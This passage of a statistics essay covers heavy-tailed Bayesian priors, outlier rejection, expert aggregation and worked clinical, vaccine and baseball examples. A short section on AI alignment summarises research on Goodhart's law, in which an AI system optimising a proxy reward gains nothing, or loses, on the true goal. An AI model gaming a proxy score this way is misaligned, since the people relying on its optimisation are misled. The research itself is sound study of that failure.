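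The posterior returns to the prior very slowly. When x is 100, about 15% of the posterior probability still lies near the observation, and when x is 10,000, about 1.7% does. Over the same range, the posterior mean moves away from the prior, from roughly 15 to roughly 175, because the observation grows faster than the probability near it shrinks. In general, if the credences differ by g, the probability near the observation falls like x^(−g) and contributes an amount proportional to x^(1−g) to the mean. Any positive gap is enough for the distribution to return to the prior, but the mean returns only when the gap exceeds one. The older conditions are therefore stricter than rejection requires, but not too strict for an analyst who intends to report the posterior mean.

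A falling tail ratio is not enough by itself either. With a normal prior of standard deviation 1 and normal errors of standard deviation 2, the ratio of the prior density to the error density falls to zero faster than any exponential, yet the posterior mean is x/5 however large the observation x is. The error density must also become locally flat in its tails, which a normal density never does.

When the two tails are proportional to each other, the posterior splits its probability between the two sources. Andrade and Omey show that if p(x)/f(x) tends to a constant α, then m(x)/f(x) tends to 1 + α. They also write that the posterior rejects the outlier in this case, but their own limit contradicts this. Dividing by 1 + α leaves a share 1/(1+α) of the probability with the prior, and the rest follows the observation. For two identical Cauchys, α is 1 and each source keeps half, as symmetry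 requires. If the error has three times the scale of the prior, α is one third and the prior keeps three quarters. Scale therefore determines the split when the tails fall at the same rate, but it does not affect the limit when one tail is heavier.

### The same result in AI alignment

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse it with nearly the same mathematics. They write the score that an AI system optimises as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is an independent error, and they consider only outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold t. V corresponds to θ, and U to the observation. If the error is subexponential and its tail probability exceeds that of V by more than a factor of t^p for some p greater than 1, then as t grows, the average V of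 the selected outcomes tends to the average with no selection at all. Selecting hard on the score then does nothing for the true goal, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. The posterior mean needs the same gap of more than one power of t. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues also examined open-source reward models, which score the outputs of language models during training, and found their scores consistent with light tails. This is only indirect evidence about the errors, and both selection theorems assume that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a dependent case in which large errors tend to accompany low values, and selection drives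 the true goal to its minimum. Selection can also do harm without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that when scores are normally distributed, and wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, picking the best-scored of n answers first helps and then hurts as n grows.

### Rejection is gradual

The theorems describe the limit as a conflict grows, but any real conflict is finite. The six observations from the earlier example, 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9, 2.2 and 25.5, show how the posterior approaches that limit when the first five stay fixed and the last moves outwards. The prior for θ is flat. The table compares normal errors with Student-t errors on five degrees of freedom, both with scale 1.

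| Sixth observation | Posterior mean, normal errors | Posterior mean, Student-t errors | Standard deviation, Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.61 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 1.83 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.92 | 1.68 | 0.51 |
| 25.5 | 5.50 | 1.57 | 0.51 |
| Left out | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.51 |

As the sixth value increases, it at first pulls the mean up about as strongly with Student-t errors as with normal errors. Its influence peaks when the value is around 5 and then declines, but even at 25.5, about 24 units from the other observations, the mean has not quite returned to 1.51. The remaining displacement is roughly inversely proportional to the distance. The model discounts the value gradually instead of discarding it at some threshold. This is an advantage over the common practice of deleting any observation beyond a fixed cut-off, where a tiny difference in a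 reading can determine whether it counts in full or not at all.

The standard deviation also rises and then falls. O'Hagan described this in 1981 as a moment of indecision, when the conflict is large enough to cast doubt on one of the sources but not yet large enough to show which one. The effect is slight in the table because five observations agree and only one is an outlier. It is clearer when a prior is combined with a single observation. With a normal prior of variance 1 and Cauchy errors of scale 1, the posterior variance is 0.86 when the observation is at 2, about 1.15 when it is at 4, and 1.07 when it is at 6, and it approaches 1 as the observation moves further out. An observation at 4 therefore leaves the analyst less certain about θ than before. With normal errors of the same scale, the variance would be 0.5 wherever the observation fell.

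Moderate conflicts are thus the hardest for a heavy-tailed model to handle, and the choice of tail matters most for them. A Student-t with three degrees of freedom and one with five lead to nearly the same posterior when the sources are far apart, but at three or four units they can give the conflicting source different weights.

### When a trace remains

An outlier can be rejected completely when the unknown is a location parameter, but Andrade and O’Hagan show that it always keeps some influence when the unknown is a scale, such as the typical size σ of the errors. An observation y then has density (1/σ)h(y/σ). If h falls like a power with exponent ρ+1, the ratio that tended to 1 in Dawid's proof tends to σ^ρ instead, and the limiting posterior is the prior multiplied by σ^ρ. In this limit the exact size of y no longer matters, but a very large y still shifts the posterior towards larger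 σ.

Suppose the prior for σ is proportional to σ^(−6)e^(−8/σ), which has a mean of 2. One infinitely distant observation with Cauchy errors, for which ρ is 1, raises the mean only to 2.67. Errors with lighter tails raise it more, to 4 for Student-t errors with two degrees of freedom and to 8 with three.

Taking logarithms turns σ into a location parameter but does not restore complete rejection, because it also turns the power-law tail of y into an exponential tail for log y. An exponential tail has a bounded influence that never fades. On the original scale, this influence is the factor σ^ρ.

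The trace reappears when the centre and spread of the data are both unknown, as is usual in practice. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) shows that, with Student-t errors of ν degrees of freedom, each outlier contributes a factor of σ^ν to the limiting posterior. The outliers no longer pull the centre towards them, but they still inflate the estimated spread. Desgagné proved in 2015 that power-law tails are not heavy enough to remove the outliers' influence completely in such models. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (2023) reports that the same holds for linear regression.

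*Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (Desgagné, 2015) remedies this with a still heavier tail, which falls roughly like 1/(|z|(log|z|)^b) with b greater than 1. Substituting z = y/σ and dividing by σ gives 1/(|y|(log|y| − log σ)^b). As y grows, log σ becomes negligible beside log|y|, so σ cancels and the outlier loses its influence on the posterior. But few analysts use such densities. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) calls the Student-t the preferred robust choice for Bayesian regression, and dismisses an earlier proof by the same author partly because it assumed an error distribution that nobody uses in practice. Most applied work therefore accepts partial rejection, which protects the centre of the posterior better than its width.

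## Several experts and several observations

Five observations that agree with each other may outweigh a prior that would outweigh any one of them alone. O'Hagan's 1990 work on credence gives a rule for such cases, which adds the credences of the sources that agree. If the sources form separate groups, the posterior follows the group with the largest total credence as the groups move far apart.

### Adding credences

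O'Hagan and Pericchi illustrate the rule with a prior of credence 9 and several agreeing Cauchy observations, each of credence 2. The posterior stays with the prior when there are four observations, whose total credence is 8, but moves to the observations when a fifth raises the total to 10.

Credences add because the densities of independent sources multiply. Suppose the prior is centred at 0 and n Cauchy observations lie at a distant value x. If θ is near 0, the observations together contribute a factor of about x^(−2n) to the posterior density. If θ is near x, the observations fit well but the prior contributes a factor of about x^(−9). The odds in favour of the observations therefore change with distance like x^(2n−9), which is 1/x for four observations and x for five. With more than two groups, placing θ in one group reduces the posterior density by a power of distance equal to the total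 credence of all the others, and this reduction is smallest for the group with the largest total credence.

A modeller can use this rule to decide in advance how much contrary evidence should overturn an expert. However, the rule describes a limit, and it can fail until the observations are very far from the prior. Suppose the prior is a Student-t with eight degrees of freedom, which has credence 9, and all scales are 1. For four observations at the same distant value x, the odds in their favour are about 4,400/x. At a distance of 100, the odds still favour the observations by 44 to 1, although under the rule the prior should win. The odds become even only at a distance of about 4,400. The constant is so large because this prior reaches its full rate of decline only several units from its centre, so its density far out is much higher than 1/x⁹.

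It is therefore safer to choose the tails with the rule and then calculate the odds at a realistic distance. Suppose a modeller wants one contrary report to leave the expert's estimate almost untouched, but three reports that agree with each other to displace it. A Student-t prior with four degrees of freedom has credence 5, and one, two and three Cauchy reports have total credences of 2, 4 and 6. If the reports lie 20 units from the prior's centre and all scales are again 1, the odds favour the expert by more than 100 to 1 after one report, are about even after two, and favour the reports by more than 200 to 1 after three. Before any data arrive, the modeller can ask the expert whether these odds seem reasonable.

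### What counts as one source

All of this assumes that the errors are independent. A Student-t error is equivalent to a normal error with an unknown variance, so a model with several observations must specify whether each has its own variance or all share one. If each has its own, the densities multiply and n observations with d degrees of freedom have a total credence of n(d+1). If they share a variance, their joint density is proportional to

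[d + Σ(xᵢ−θ)²]^(−(d+n)/2),

and the group's credence is only d+n. Five Cauchy observations then have a total of 6 instead of 10, which is not enough to displace the prior of credence 9.

A shared variance also prevents the model from rejecting a single member of the group. The sum of squared deviations from θ equals the sum of squared deviations from the observations' average, plus n times the squared distance from that average to θ. With a flat prior, the posterior is therefore centred on the average, however far out one value lies. For the earlier six observations, with the outlier at 25.5, independent Student-t errors with five degrees of freedom gave a posterior mean of 1.57. With one shared variance and the same degrees of freedom, the mean is 5.5, as with normal errors, and the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 11.9. The outlier reduces the weight of all six observations equally, so if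 the group conflicts with a prior, the posterior keeps or rejects the group as a whole.

The same choice arises when a prior covers many quantities at once. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2016) recounts Mike West's 1984 point that a multivariate Student-t is the wrong remedy when a prior is right about most quantities and wrong about a few, because it applies a single scale to all of them. Each quantity needs its own heavy-tailed prior. Similarly, a model of a panel of experts can give each expert a separate error if one of them may have misunderstood the question, or include a shared error if they may all have relied on the same bad evidence.

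### Experts who read the same papers

Experts in a small field tend to read the same papers and make the same assumptions. Suppose each expert's estimate equals θ plus a bias shared by the panel plus an individual error. If ten experts agree on a value far from θ, either the shared bias is large or ten separate errors are all large and happen to match. The panel's total credence is the smaller of the bias's credence and the sum of the individual errors' credences. Adding experts raises only the sum, so the total cannot exceed the bias's credence.

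The table gives the total credence of a panel whose members agree. Each error has Cauchy tails, including the common bias in the last column.

| Number of experts | Independent errors | One shared unknown variance | Common bias plus individual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 | 2 |

Under the rule, it takes eleven agreeing Cauchy observations to override the panel of ten if the experts' errors are independent, six if they share a variance, and two if they share a bias. An analyst who treats experts with a shared bias as independent therefore gives them ten times the credence they should have.

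The shared-variance model also gives such a panel too much weight. It treats close agreement as a sign that the variance is small, but experts who relied on the same flawed paper would agree closely too.

*Elicitation of Weibull priors* (2010), a paper on eliciting reliability judgements, treats an expert's opinion as if it came from a sample of imaginary past observations. Two experts are then dependent if their samples overlap. For example, if each sample has 20 observations and 15 of them are in both, the two experts together contribute 25 distinct observations, not 40. The paper leaves dependent experts out of its method because statisticians still disagreed about how to treat them.

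Such overlap seems to be common. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a 2017 analysis by Wilson in which 93% of the elicitation studies examined had correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher. The pattern was more mixed among the comparison's own three experts. One pair tended to err in the same direction, another pair tended to err in opposite directions, and the third pair's errors seemed unrelated.

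If judgements are normally distributed and every pair of experts has correlation ρ, N equally good experts are worth N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) points out that this number approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows. At a correlation of 0.67, ten experts are worth 1.4 independent experts, and no panel can be worth more than 1.5. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) reaches the same conclusion from the panel's average error. Adding experts reduces the error from individual mistakes but not the error the experts share.

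*Tell Me Why* (2025) derives the corresponding weights for probabilities. The combined log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the sum of the experts' own contributions, each multiplied by 1/(1+(N−1)ρ). Suppose the prior odds are even and ten experts each have evidence worth 2 in log-odds, or odds of about 7 to 1. If the experts are independent, the combined odds are almost 500 million to 1. If their correlation ρ is 0.67, the combined odds are 17 to 1. The paper also shows that experts' stated reasons add value when ρ is between 0 and 1, because they help separate new information from information that others have already used.

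Correlations between experts' errors may still understate the risk of a common bias when tails matter. They mostly reflect ordinary errors, whereas the credence of a common bias depends on rare, large ones. Two experts could often disagree on routine questions and still share an assumption that is badly wrong on the question at hand. A facilitator may learn more about this risk by asking which sources and assumptions the experts share than by calculating correlations from test questions.

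### Groups of quantities and tails that differ by direction

Hierarchical models, like those for the baseball players, pull the estimates of many related quantities towards a common centre. With a normal distribution for the true values, one exceptional case can almost eliminate this pull for all the others. Suppose nine groups have observations with a variance of 1.125, of which measurement error accounts for 1. The estimated variance of the true values is 0.125, and the model pulls each observation 89% of the way to the centre. If the nine average 0 and a tenth group is observed at 20, the variance of the observations rises to 41, the estimated variance of the true values rises to 40, and the pull falls to about 2%. Angers and Berger addressed this problem in 1991 by giving the true values a heavy-tailed distribution. The estimate for the exceptional group can then stay near its observation,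 while the estimates for the other groups still draw on each other's data.

When a prior covers two quantities, its tails can also be thicker in some directions than in others. A bivariate Cauchy has credence 3 in every direction, while the product of two separate Cauchys has credence 2 if only one quantity is far from its centre and 4 if both are equally far. With the product, data can therefore overturn the expert more easily on one quantity than on both at once. In 1998, Le and O'Hagan developed a class of bivariate distributions whose tail thickness depends on direction, which lets a modeller choose this behaviour. An expert who derived both estimates from one theory should probably have a prior that data can easily overturn on both together, but the product makes that harder.

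### How many bad observations a model can reject

Adding credences works best when the typical size of the errors, σ, is known. If σ must be estimated, outliers also inflate the estimate, unless the errors have log-regularly varying tails, which fall roughly like 1/|z| times a power of 1/log|z|.

Desgagné's theorem in *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* requires the sound observations to outnumber the outliers on each side. With six sound observations, the posterior can therefore reject five outliers far below them and five far above. This fits O'Hagan's rule, because a log-regularly varying density falls like the inverse of distance, apart from a logarithmic factor. Every observation then has the same credence of 1, and the posterior follows the largest group.

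Desgagné keeps the normal density for the central 95% of the probability and replaces only the tails. He tested this distribution on the whole numbers from −10 to 10 plus one observation that he moved from 0 to 100. That observation's influence peaked near 16 and then faded. With normal errors, an observation at 100 raised the estimated standard deviation to 21.65.

For Student-t errors, *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* gives a stricter limit. With ν degrees of freedom, outliers must make up less than 1/(ν+1) of the data, which is one half for Cauchy errors, one fifth for four degrees of freedom and one eleventh for ten. Gagnon tested the limit on a regression with 20 observations and ten degrees of freedom. The fit was robust to one outlier and borderline with two, but three shifted it almost as much as they shifted a normal model's fit. If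 the error scale σ had been known, the 17 agreeing observations would have outweighed the 3 outliers, since all had equal tails. Each outlier multiplies the limiting posterior by σ^ν, so with lighter tails a few outliers can more easily inflate σ until they no longer look unusual.

These limits concern extremely distant outliers, and moderate ones can be harder to handle. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* re-analyses an experiment that recorded how quickly rats crossed a box after different numbers of electric shocks. A normal model of all the data gives a slope of −0.61. A method that ignores how large an error is beyond a threshold gives −0.41, close to the normal result without the outliers. The outliers still visibly influenced the fit with Desgagné's distribution, even though it provably rejects them completely in the limit. Student-t errors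 with about one degree of freedom did better, despite their lighter tails. Desgagné's curve falls even faster than the normal just beyond its central part, before its heavy tails begin, and many of the outliers were not very far out.

### When the conflicting source is the prior

Most of the results above concern rejecting data. Gagnon studied the opposite case, in which an expert's priors for regression coefficients conflict with data that the analyst trusts. He compared how priors with three kinds of tail behave under the two conflicts described earlier, a misplaced centre and an overconfident spread. Two of these priors are the log-Pareto-tailed normal, which is Desgagné's distribution, and the constant-tailed normal, which replaces the normal tails with a constant positive density.

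| Prior | Centre moves far from the data | Spread shrinks towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t with γ degrees of freedom | Rejected, but a factor of σ^γ remains | Not rejected |
| Log-Pareto-tailed normal | Rejected with no trace | Rejected slowly and only in part |
| Constant-tailed normal | Rejected, but a factor of 1/σ remains | Rejected, but a factor of 1/σ remains |

The differences are small in practice when a prior's centre is misplaced. Gagnon simulated a regression with 100 observations and one conflicting prior. In the limit, a Student-t prior with four degrees of freedom raises the expected error variance by only about 4% compared with the log-Pareto prior, although the Student-t needs a larger conflict to get close to that limit. The log-Pareto prior resembles the normal more closely when there is no conflict, but for the same reason it has the most influence of the three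 when the conflict is moderate.

The difference matters more for an overconfident expert. With four degrees of freedom, halving the spread of a Student-t prior divides its density near distant data by about 16, so the expert can defeat the protection by stating a narrower range. With log-Pareto tails, the same change alters only a logarithm, but the prior density still falls in proportion to one over the distance from the expert's centre, so some pull remains. Constant tails remove this pull, but the area under the curve is then infinite, so the prior is not a probability distribution. It cannot represent an expert's belief about how likely extreme values are, and the analyst cannot use it when there are more coefficients than observations. Since experts often give ranges that are too narrow, a Student-t prior fitted directly to their quartiles protects less than its reputation suggests.

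Gagnon's result for log-Pareto priors also requires the number of observations plus the number of sound priors to exceed the number of misplaced priors by at least 2p − 1, where p is the number of coefficients. With five coefficients and two misplaced priors, eight observations meet this condition. The theorem treats the coefficients as independent in the prior, so it does not cover an expert whose errors about several coefficients have a common cause.

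### Which cases have proofs

Most proofs since 2024 concern bad observations. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* covers regression with almost any Student-t-like or log-regularly varying errors, and its method extends to some generalized linear models, a class that includes models for counts and waiting times. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* had already described how the posterior behaves under a heavy-tailed alternative to the gamma model. For counts, there are now both proofs that outliers lose their influence and experiments with finite data. Pia and Vanhatalo added up to ten copies of one outlier to 100 regular observations. The ordinary Poisson model was very sensitive to the number of copies, while one of their heavy-tailed variants was robust to errors in either the count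 or the explanatory variable.

*Robust Bayesian Inference for Censored Survival Models* (2025) proves complete rejection for survival times, including when a study ends before the event occurs. The result covers the posterior's width as well as its centre, but it depends on an extremely heavy tail with two logarithmic factors, and the same model with one factor fails. For observations with several components, *Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture* (2025) proves complete rejection for a specially built distribution and shows that typical multivariate heavy-tailed models do not achieve it.

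*Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global--local shrinkage priors* (2026) combines Student-t errors with heavy-tailed priors on many coefficients. It states that, as one observation becomes extreme, the posterior mean of the coefficients approaches what it would be without that observation. This is hard to reconcile with Gagnon's result that an extreme observation keeps some influence under Student-t errors when their scale is unknown, since a larger error scale can also change how strongly the priors pull the coefficients. The weaker claim that the estimate stays bounded is better supported.

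Conflicting priors have received less attention. Gagnon expects his results to hold for generalized linear models but did not prove it, and he left open how conflicts resolve when a prior links the coefficients. His simple proof for bad observations assumes that the prior does not conflict with the sound data. He writes that similar results should be possible when some data and some priors are both wrong, but he did not work them out. An analyst who combines a panel of related experts with a few unreliable records faces all these complications together, so must calculate how the posterior responds when each source is wrong.

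## Heavy tails for probabilities and rates

Probabilities and event rates are not location parameters, so Dawid's theorem does not apply to them directly. A prior can also have heavy tails on one scale and light tails on another, so the analyst needs to know which scale determines how a conflict between the prior and the data is resolved.

### Which scale counts

A rate has a lognormal prior if its logarithm has a normal distribution. If the median rate is 1 and the log-rate has a standard deviation of 1, the prior density falls by a factor of about 28,000 between rates of 10 and 100. An exponential density with mean 1 falls by a factor of about 10³⁹ over the same range. The lognormal is therefore heavy-tailed as a distribution of rates, although the corresponding normal distribution of log-rates is light-tailed.

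Whether a lognormal prior behaves like a heavy-tailed one depends on the scale on which the data's errors have a constant size. Suppose the prior has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and an instrument measures the rate as 20. If the instrument's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 whatever the true rate, the posterior mean is about 19.8, and the prior's influence fades as the reading grows, as it would with a heavy-tailed prior. If the errors are instead proportional to the rate, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the posterior median is √20, or about 4.5. For a reading of 2,000, it is √2,000, or about 45. The posterior median is always halfway between the prior median and the reading on the log scale, because the prior and the errors are both normal there with the same standard deviation.

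Errors in event rates are mostly proportional. An estimate based on x events has a relative error of about 1/√x, whether the events occur once a day or once a century. If an expert's lognormal prior is centred on 1 event per century, the data suggest 100, and both are equally precise on the log scale, the posterior settles on about 10 per century, which neither source supports. Despite its long upper tail, the lognormal produces the same kind of compromise as two normal distributions.

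The lognormal counts as light-tailed under Andrade and O'Hagan's regular-variation test, even on the scale of rates, because each successive doubling of a large rate reduces the density by a larger factor.

### Familiar priors on the log scale

To move a prior from a rate to its logarithm, multiply the density by the rate. A gamma prior with shape α and rate parameter β has a density proportional to θ^(α−1)e^(−βθ). With η for the log-rate, it becomes

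p(η) ∝ exp(αη − βe^η).

As the rate becomes small, this density falls exponentially, in proportion to e^(αη). As the rate becomes large, βe^η dominates and the density falls faster than any normal curve. For a beta prior with parameters a and b, the same change of variables, now to the log-odds scale, gives a density proportional to e^(aη)/(1+e^η)^(a+b), which has exponential tails on both sides.

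| Prior | Tail towards small values, log scale | Tail towards large values, log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Beta with parameters a and b | Exponential with rate a | Exponential with rate b |
| Gamma with shape α | Exponential with rate α | Lighter than normal |
| Lognormal | Normal | Normal |
| Student-t on the rate itself, positive half, d degrees of freedom | Exponential with rate 1 | Exponential with rate d |
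| Cauchy on the log-odds or log-rate | Power, credence 2 | Power, credence 2 |

Only the last prior has heavy tails on the log scale. Even a Student-t prior placed directly on the rate loses its power-law tail on that scale, because a power of the rate is an exponential function of the log-rate.

### A theorem for binomial data

In *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009) proved what they call the Polynomial Tails Comparison Theorem, which applies to data that do not fit Dawid's location model. In the theorem, the data stay fixed while the prior moves away from them.

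Let L(η) be the likelihood, and let the prior on η be a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom centred at μ. Suppose that the area under L at distances greater than m from zero shrinks at least as fast as m^(−(ν+1+ε)) for some ε > 0. Then, as μ goes to ±∞, the posterior density at every fixed η approaches the posterior density under a uniform prior on η.

The proof splits the η axis at a distance of μ^k from zero, where k is slightly less than 1. Within that distance, the prior is nearly flat because its centre is so far away. Its relative variation there is at most of order μ^(k−1), which tends to zero. Beyond that distance, the prior may be large because its peak lies there, but the likelihood has very little area, of order μ^(−k(ν+1+ε)). If k is close enough to 1, this area shrinks faster than the prior's density near the data, which is of order μ^(−(ν+1)), so the contribution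 from the region around the prior's peak becomes negligible as μ grows.

For x successes in n trials, the likelihood as a function of the log-odds η is e^(xη)/(1+e^η)^n. It falls like e^(xη) towards small probabilities and like e^(−(n−x)η) towards large ones. If there is at least one success and one failure, both tails are exponential, which is fast enough for the theorem to apply with any number of degrees of freedom. If there are no successes, the likelihood levels off towards small probabilities, so its area is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

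When the theorem does apply, the prior acts in the limit as if it were uniform on the log-odds rather than on the probability. For rare events, the choice between these flat priors can change the answer by a third. After 3 successes in 1,000 trials, the posterior mean is 0.0030 with a uniform prior on the log-odds and 0.0040 with a uniform prior on the probability. An analyst who reports that the data have overridden the expert's prior should therefore say which flat prior replaced it.

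Cook (2008) comments in *robust priors* that even an "informative" Cauchy prior is in a certain sense less informative than a "non-informative" conjugate one. The normal model can illustrate this. Suppose the error standard deviation is 1 and the observation lies 20 units from the prior's center. A vague normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 pulls the posterior mean 0.20 units away from the observation. A Cauchy prior with quartiles at −0.67 and 0.67 pulls it only 0.10 units, even though its quartiles are much closer together than the normal prior's.

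### Sixteen responses in twenty patients

Fúquene and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a textbook drug trial. Experience with similar compounds suggests a response rate between 0 and 0.4, with an expected value of about 0.2. A beta prior with parameters 3 and 12 fits this. The trial then finds 16 responses in 20 patients, a rate of 0.8.

The beta posterior has parameters 19 and 16 and a mean of 0.54. Fúquene and colleagues also tried a Cauchy prior on the log-odds, with its centre and scale set to the beta prior's mean and standard deviation in log-odds, −1.52 and 0.69. With this prior, the posterior mean rises to 0.77. For 40 further patients, the forecast is about 22 responses with the beta prior and about 31 with the Cauchy prior.

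The Cauchy prior is wider than the beta prior in the middle as well as in the tails. It has half its probability within one scale unit of its centre, while the beta prior has about 69% in the same range. A fairer comparison uses a Cauchy with the same median and interquartile range as the beta prior, which requires a centre of −1.47 and a scale of 0.45. The table shows the posterior means for the trial result and for a milder one.

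| Responses | Beta prior | Cauchy prior, scale 0.69 | Cauchy prior, scale 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 0.257 | 0.259 | 0.246 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.543 | 0.765 | 0.763 |

With 16 responses the two Cauchy priors give almost exactly the same answer, so the difference between 0.54 and 0.77 comes from the tails. The extra width matters more when the conflict is mild. With 6 responses, the wider Cauchy gives nearly the same answer as the beta, while the matched Cauchy gives one closer to the expert's because its peak is sharper.

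Fúquene and colleagues also state that the beta prior's influence on the log-odds is unbounded. In their proof, one of the beta parameters grows without limit, which adds imaginary patients as it moves the prior, so the expert becomes more certain as the estimate gets worse. If the prior is always worth 15 imaginary patients, its influence is bounded. After 16 responses in 20, the posterior mean cannot fall below 16/35, or 0.46, however low the expert's estimate. That is still far enough below the observed rate of 0.80 to matter.

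### A vaccine trial in two countries

Their second example uses real data. A trial in Finland found 8 severe cases of gastroenteritis among 1,128 infants given a rotavirus vaccine and 92 among 1,145 given a placebo. Fúquene and colleagues turned this result into a prior for a trial of the same vaccine in Venezuela, where 70 of 1,112 vaccinated infants and 135 of 1,095 given a placebo had episodes.

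They compared the groups by the odds ratio, which divides the odds of illness with the vaccine by the odds without it. A value below 1 means illness was less common with the vaccine. The Finnish log odds ratio is −2.45 with a standard error of 0.36, and the Venezuelan one is −0.73 with a standard error of 0.15. The difference of 1.72 is 4.4 times the combined standard error, so the conflict is severe.

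| Source or prior | Log odds ratio | Odds ratio | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan data alone | −0.73 | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.65 |
| Normal prior from Finland | −0.99 | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Cauchy prior from Finland | −0.76 | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.63 |

With normal distributions, the Finnish trial gets about 15% of the weight because it is less precise, which changes the estimated reduction in the odds from 52% to 63%. With the Cauchy prior, the estimate moves by only 0.03 on the log scale, close to the 2σ²/x from the formula for a fading pull. A prior that James Berger proposed in 1985, a mixture of normal distributions with tails like the Cauchy's, gives the same figures and has an exact formula for the posterior mean.

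Fúquene and colleagues conclude that the normal analysis wrongly implies that children in Finland and Venezuela respond alike. A review by Parashar, Bresee and colleagues (1998), in *Rotavirus*, suggests another explanation for the difference between the two countries' results. They report that in Venezuela the vaccine prevented 48% of all rotavirus episodes, 70% of those that required hospital treatment and 88% of severe ones. The Venezuelan counts of 70 and 135 match the figure for all episodes, but the Finnish counts cover only severe cases and imply that the vaccine prevented 91% of them.

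Much of the conflict therefore comes from comparing different outcomes. Preventing 88% of severe episodes corresponds to a log odds ratio of about −2.1, which is within one standard error of the Finnish result. The trial's stated aim, in *Efficacy of the rhesus rotavirus-based quadrivalent vaccine in infants and young children* (1997), was to measure protection against dehydrating diarrhoea. This is a third outcome, for which Parashar and colleagues give 75%.

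The Cauchy prior still gave the better estimate for all episodes, because it let the data override prior information about a different quantity. But an analyst who looked no further would have concluded that the Finnish evidence did not apply in Venezuela, when it was a good guide to how well the vaccine prevented severe illness there.

A referee of the paper had raised the related objection that someone who had built a prior carefully would want it to count, or would at least want the conflict investigated. Fúquene and colleagues replied that repeating an analysis with several priors does no harm. They added that hardly anyone could say whether their belief follows a normal distribution or a Student-t with six degrees of freedom, so technical criteria such as robustness should determine the choice of tails. Their reply justifies using a heavy-tailed prior, but the vaccine trials support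 the referee's point about investigating the conflict.

### Counts of events

A Poisson model describes the number of events in a given amount of exposure, such as years of operation. If the rate is θ = e^η, the exposure is n and the count is x, the posterior density of η is proportional to exp(xη − ne^η)p(η). This density falls to zero at both ends, so its slope integrates to zero. The slope equals the density multiplied by x − nθ plus the slope of log p. The posterior average of that sum must therefore be zero, which gives

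n × (posterior mean of θ) = x + (posterior average of the slope of log p).

The left side is the posterior expected number of events over the same exposure, so the prior in effect adds events to the observed count or removes them. The same identity holds for binomial data on the log-odds scale. In the drug trial, the beta prior in effect removes 5.1 of the 16 responses, and the Cauchy prior with scale 0.69 removes 0.7.

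Pericchi, Sanso and Smith (1993), in *Posterior Cumulant Relationships in Bayesian Inference Involving the Exponential Family*, examined posterior moments for the exponential family, a class of models that includes the Poisson and the binomial. For a Poisson count far above what the expert expected, the identity gives the pull of a normal, a logistic (bell-shaped with exponential tails) or a Student-t prior on the log-rate:

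- With a normal prior of variance τ², the number of events removed is the distance between the posterior mean of η and the prior's centre, divided by τ². It grows without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of the observed rate.
- With a logistic prior of scale s, it never exceeds 1/s.
- With a Student-t prior of d degrees of freedom, it is about d+1 divided by the distance on the log scale, so it fades to zero.

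A gamma prior has a slope of α − βθ, which falls linearly as the rate θ rises. If the data show a rate far above the expert's estimate, the prior removes a number of events that grows linearly with the rate. If the rate is far below the estimate, the prior adds at most α events. An analyst who chooses a gamma prior for convenience therefore treats errors in the two directions very differently.

### A baseball example with counts

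*A Note on Bayesian Robustness for Count Data* (Fúquene and Delgado, 2012) applies the Polynomial Tails Comparison Theorem to Poisson counts. For a count x and log rate η, the likelihood falls like e^(xη) towards small rates and much faster towards large ones, so the theorem covers any count of at least one.

They illustrate it with the share of Derek Jeter's at-bats that were home runs. The prior has a median of 0.05 and a 90th percentile of 0.081. A gamma distribution with α = 6 and β = 113.5 matches these judgements, and a Cauchy distribution on the log-rate with centre −3.02 and scale 0.16 nearly matches them.

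In 2004 Jeter hit 23 home runs in 643 times at bat, a rate of 0.036. Fúquene and Delgado then created a conflict by supposing that he had hit 30 in 120, a rate of 0.25.

| Data | Observed rate | Posterior mean, gamma prior | Posterior mean, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 in 643 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| 30 in 120 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 0.24 |

In the invented season, the gamma prior pulls the estimate 11.5 below the observed 30 home runs, and the Cauchy prior pulls it about 1.3 below. Fúquene and Delgado describe the results for the real season as approximately equal, but there the Cauchy prior pulls the estimate more than twice as far as the gamma prior does. This is because they matched the priors at the 90th percentile, where the Cauchy's tail is already thick, so its centre had to be narrow. Half of the Cauchy prior's probability lies within 0.16 of its centre on the log scale, compared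 with about 0.28 for the gamma prior.

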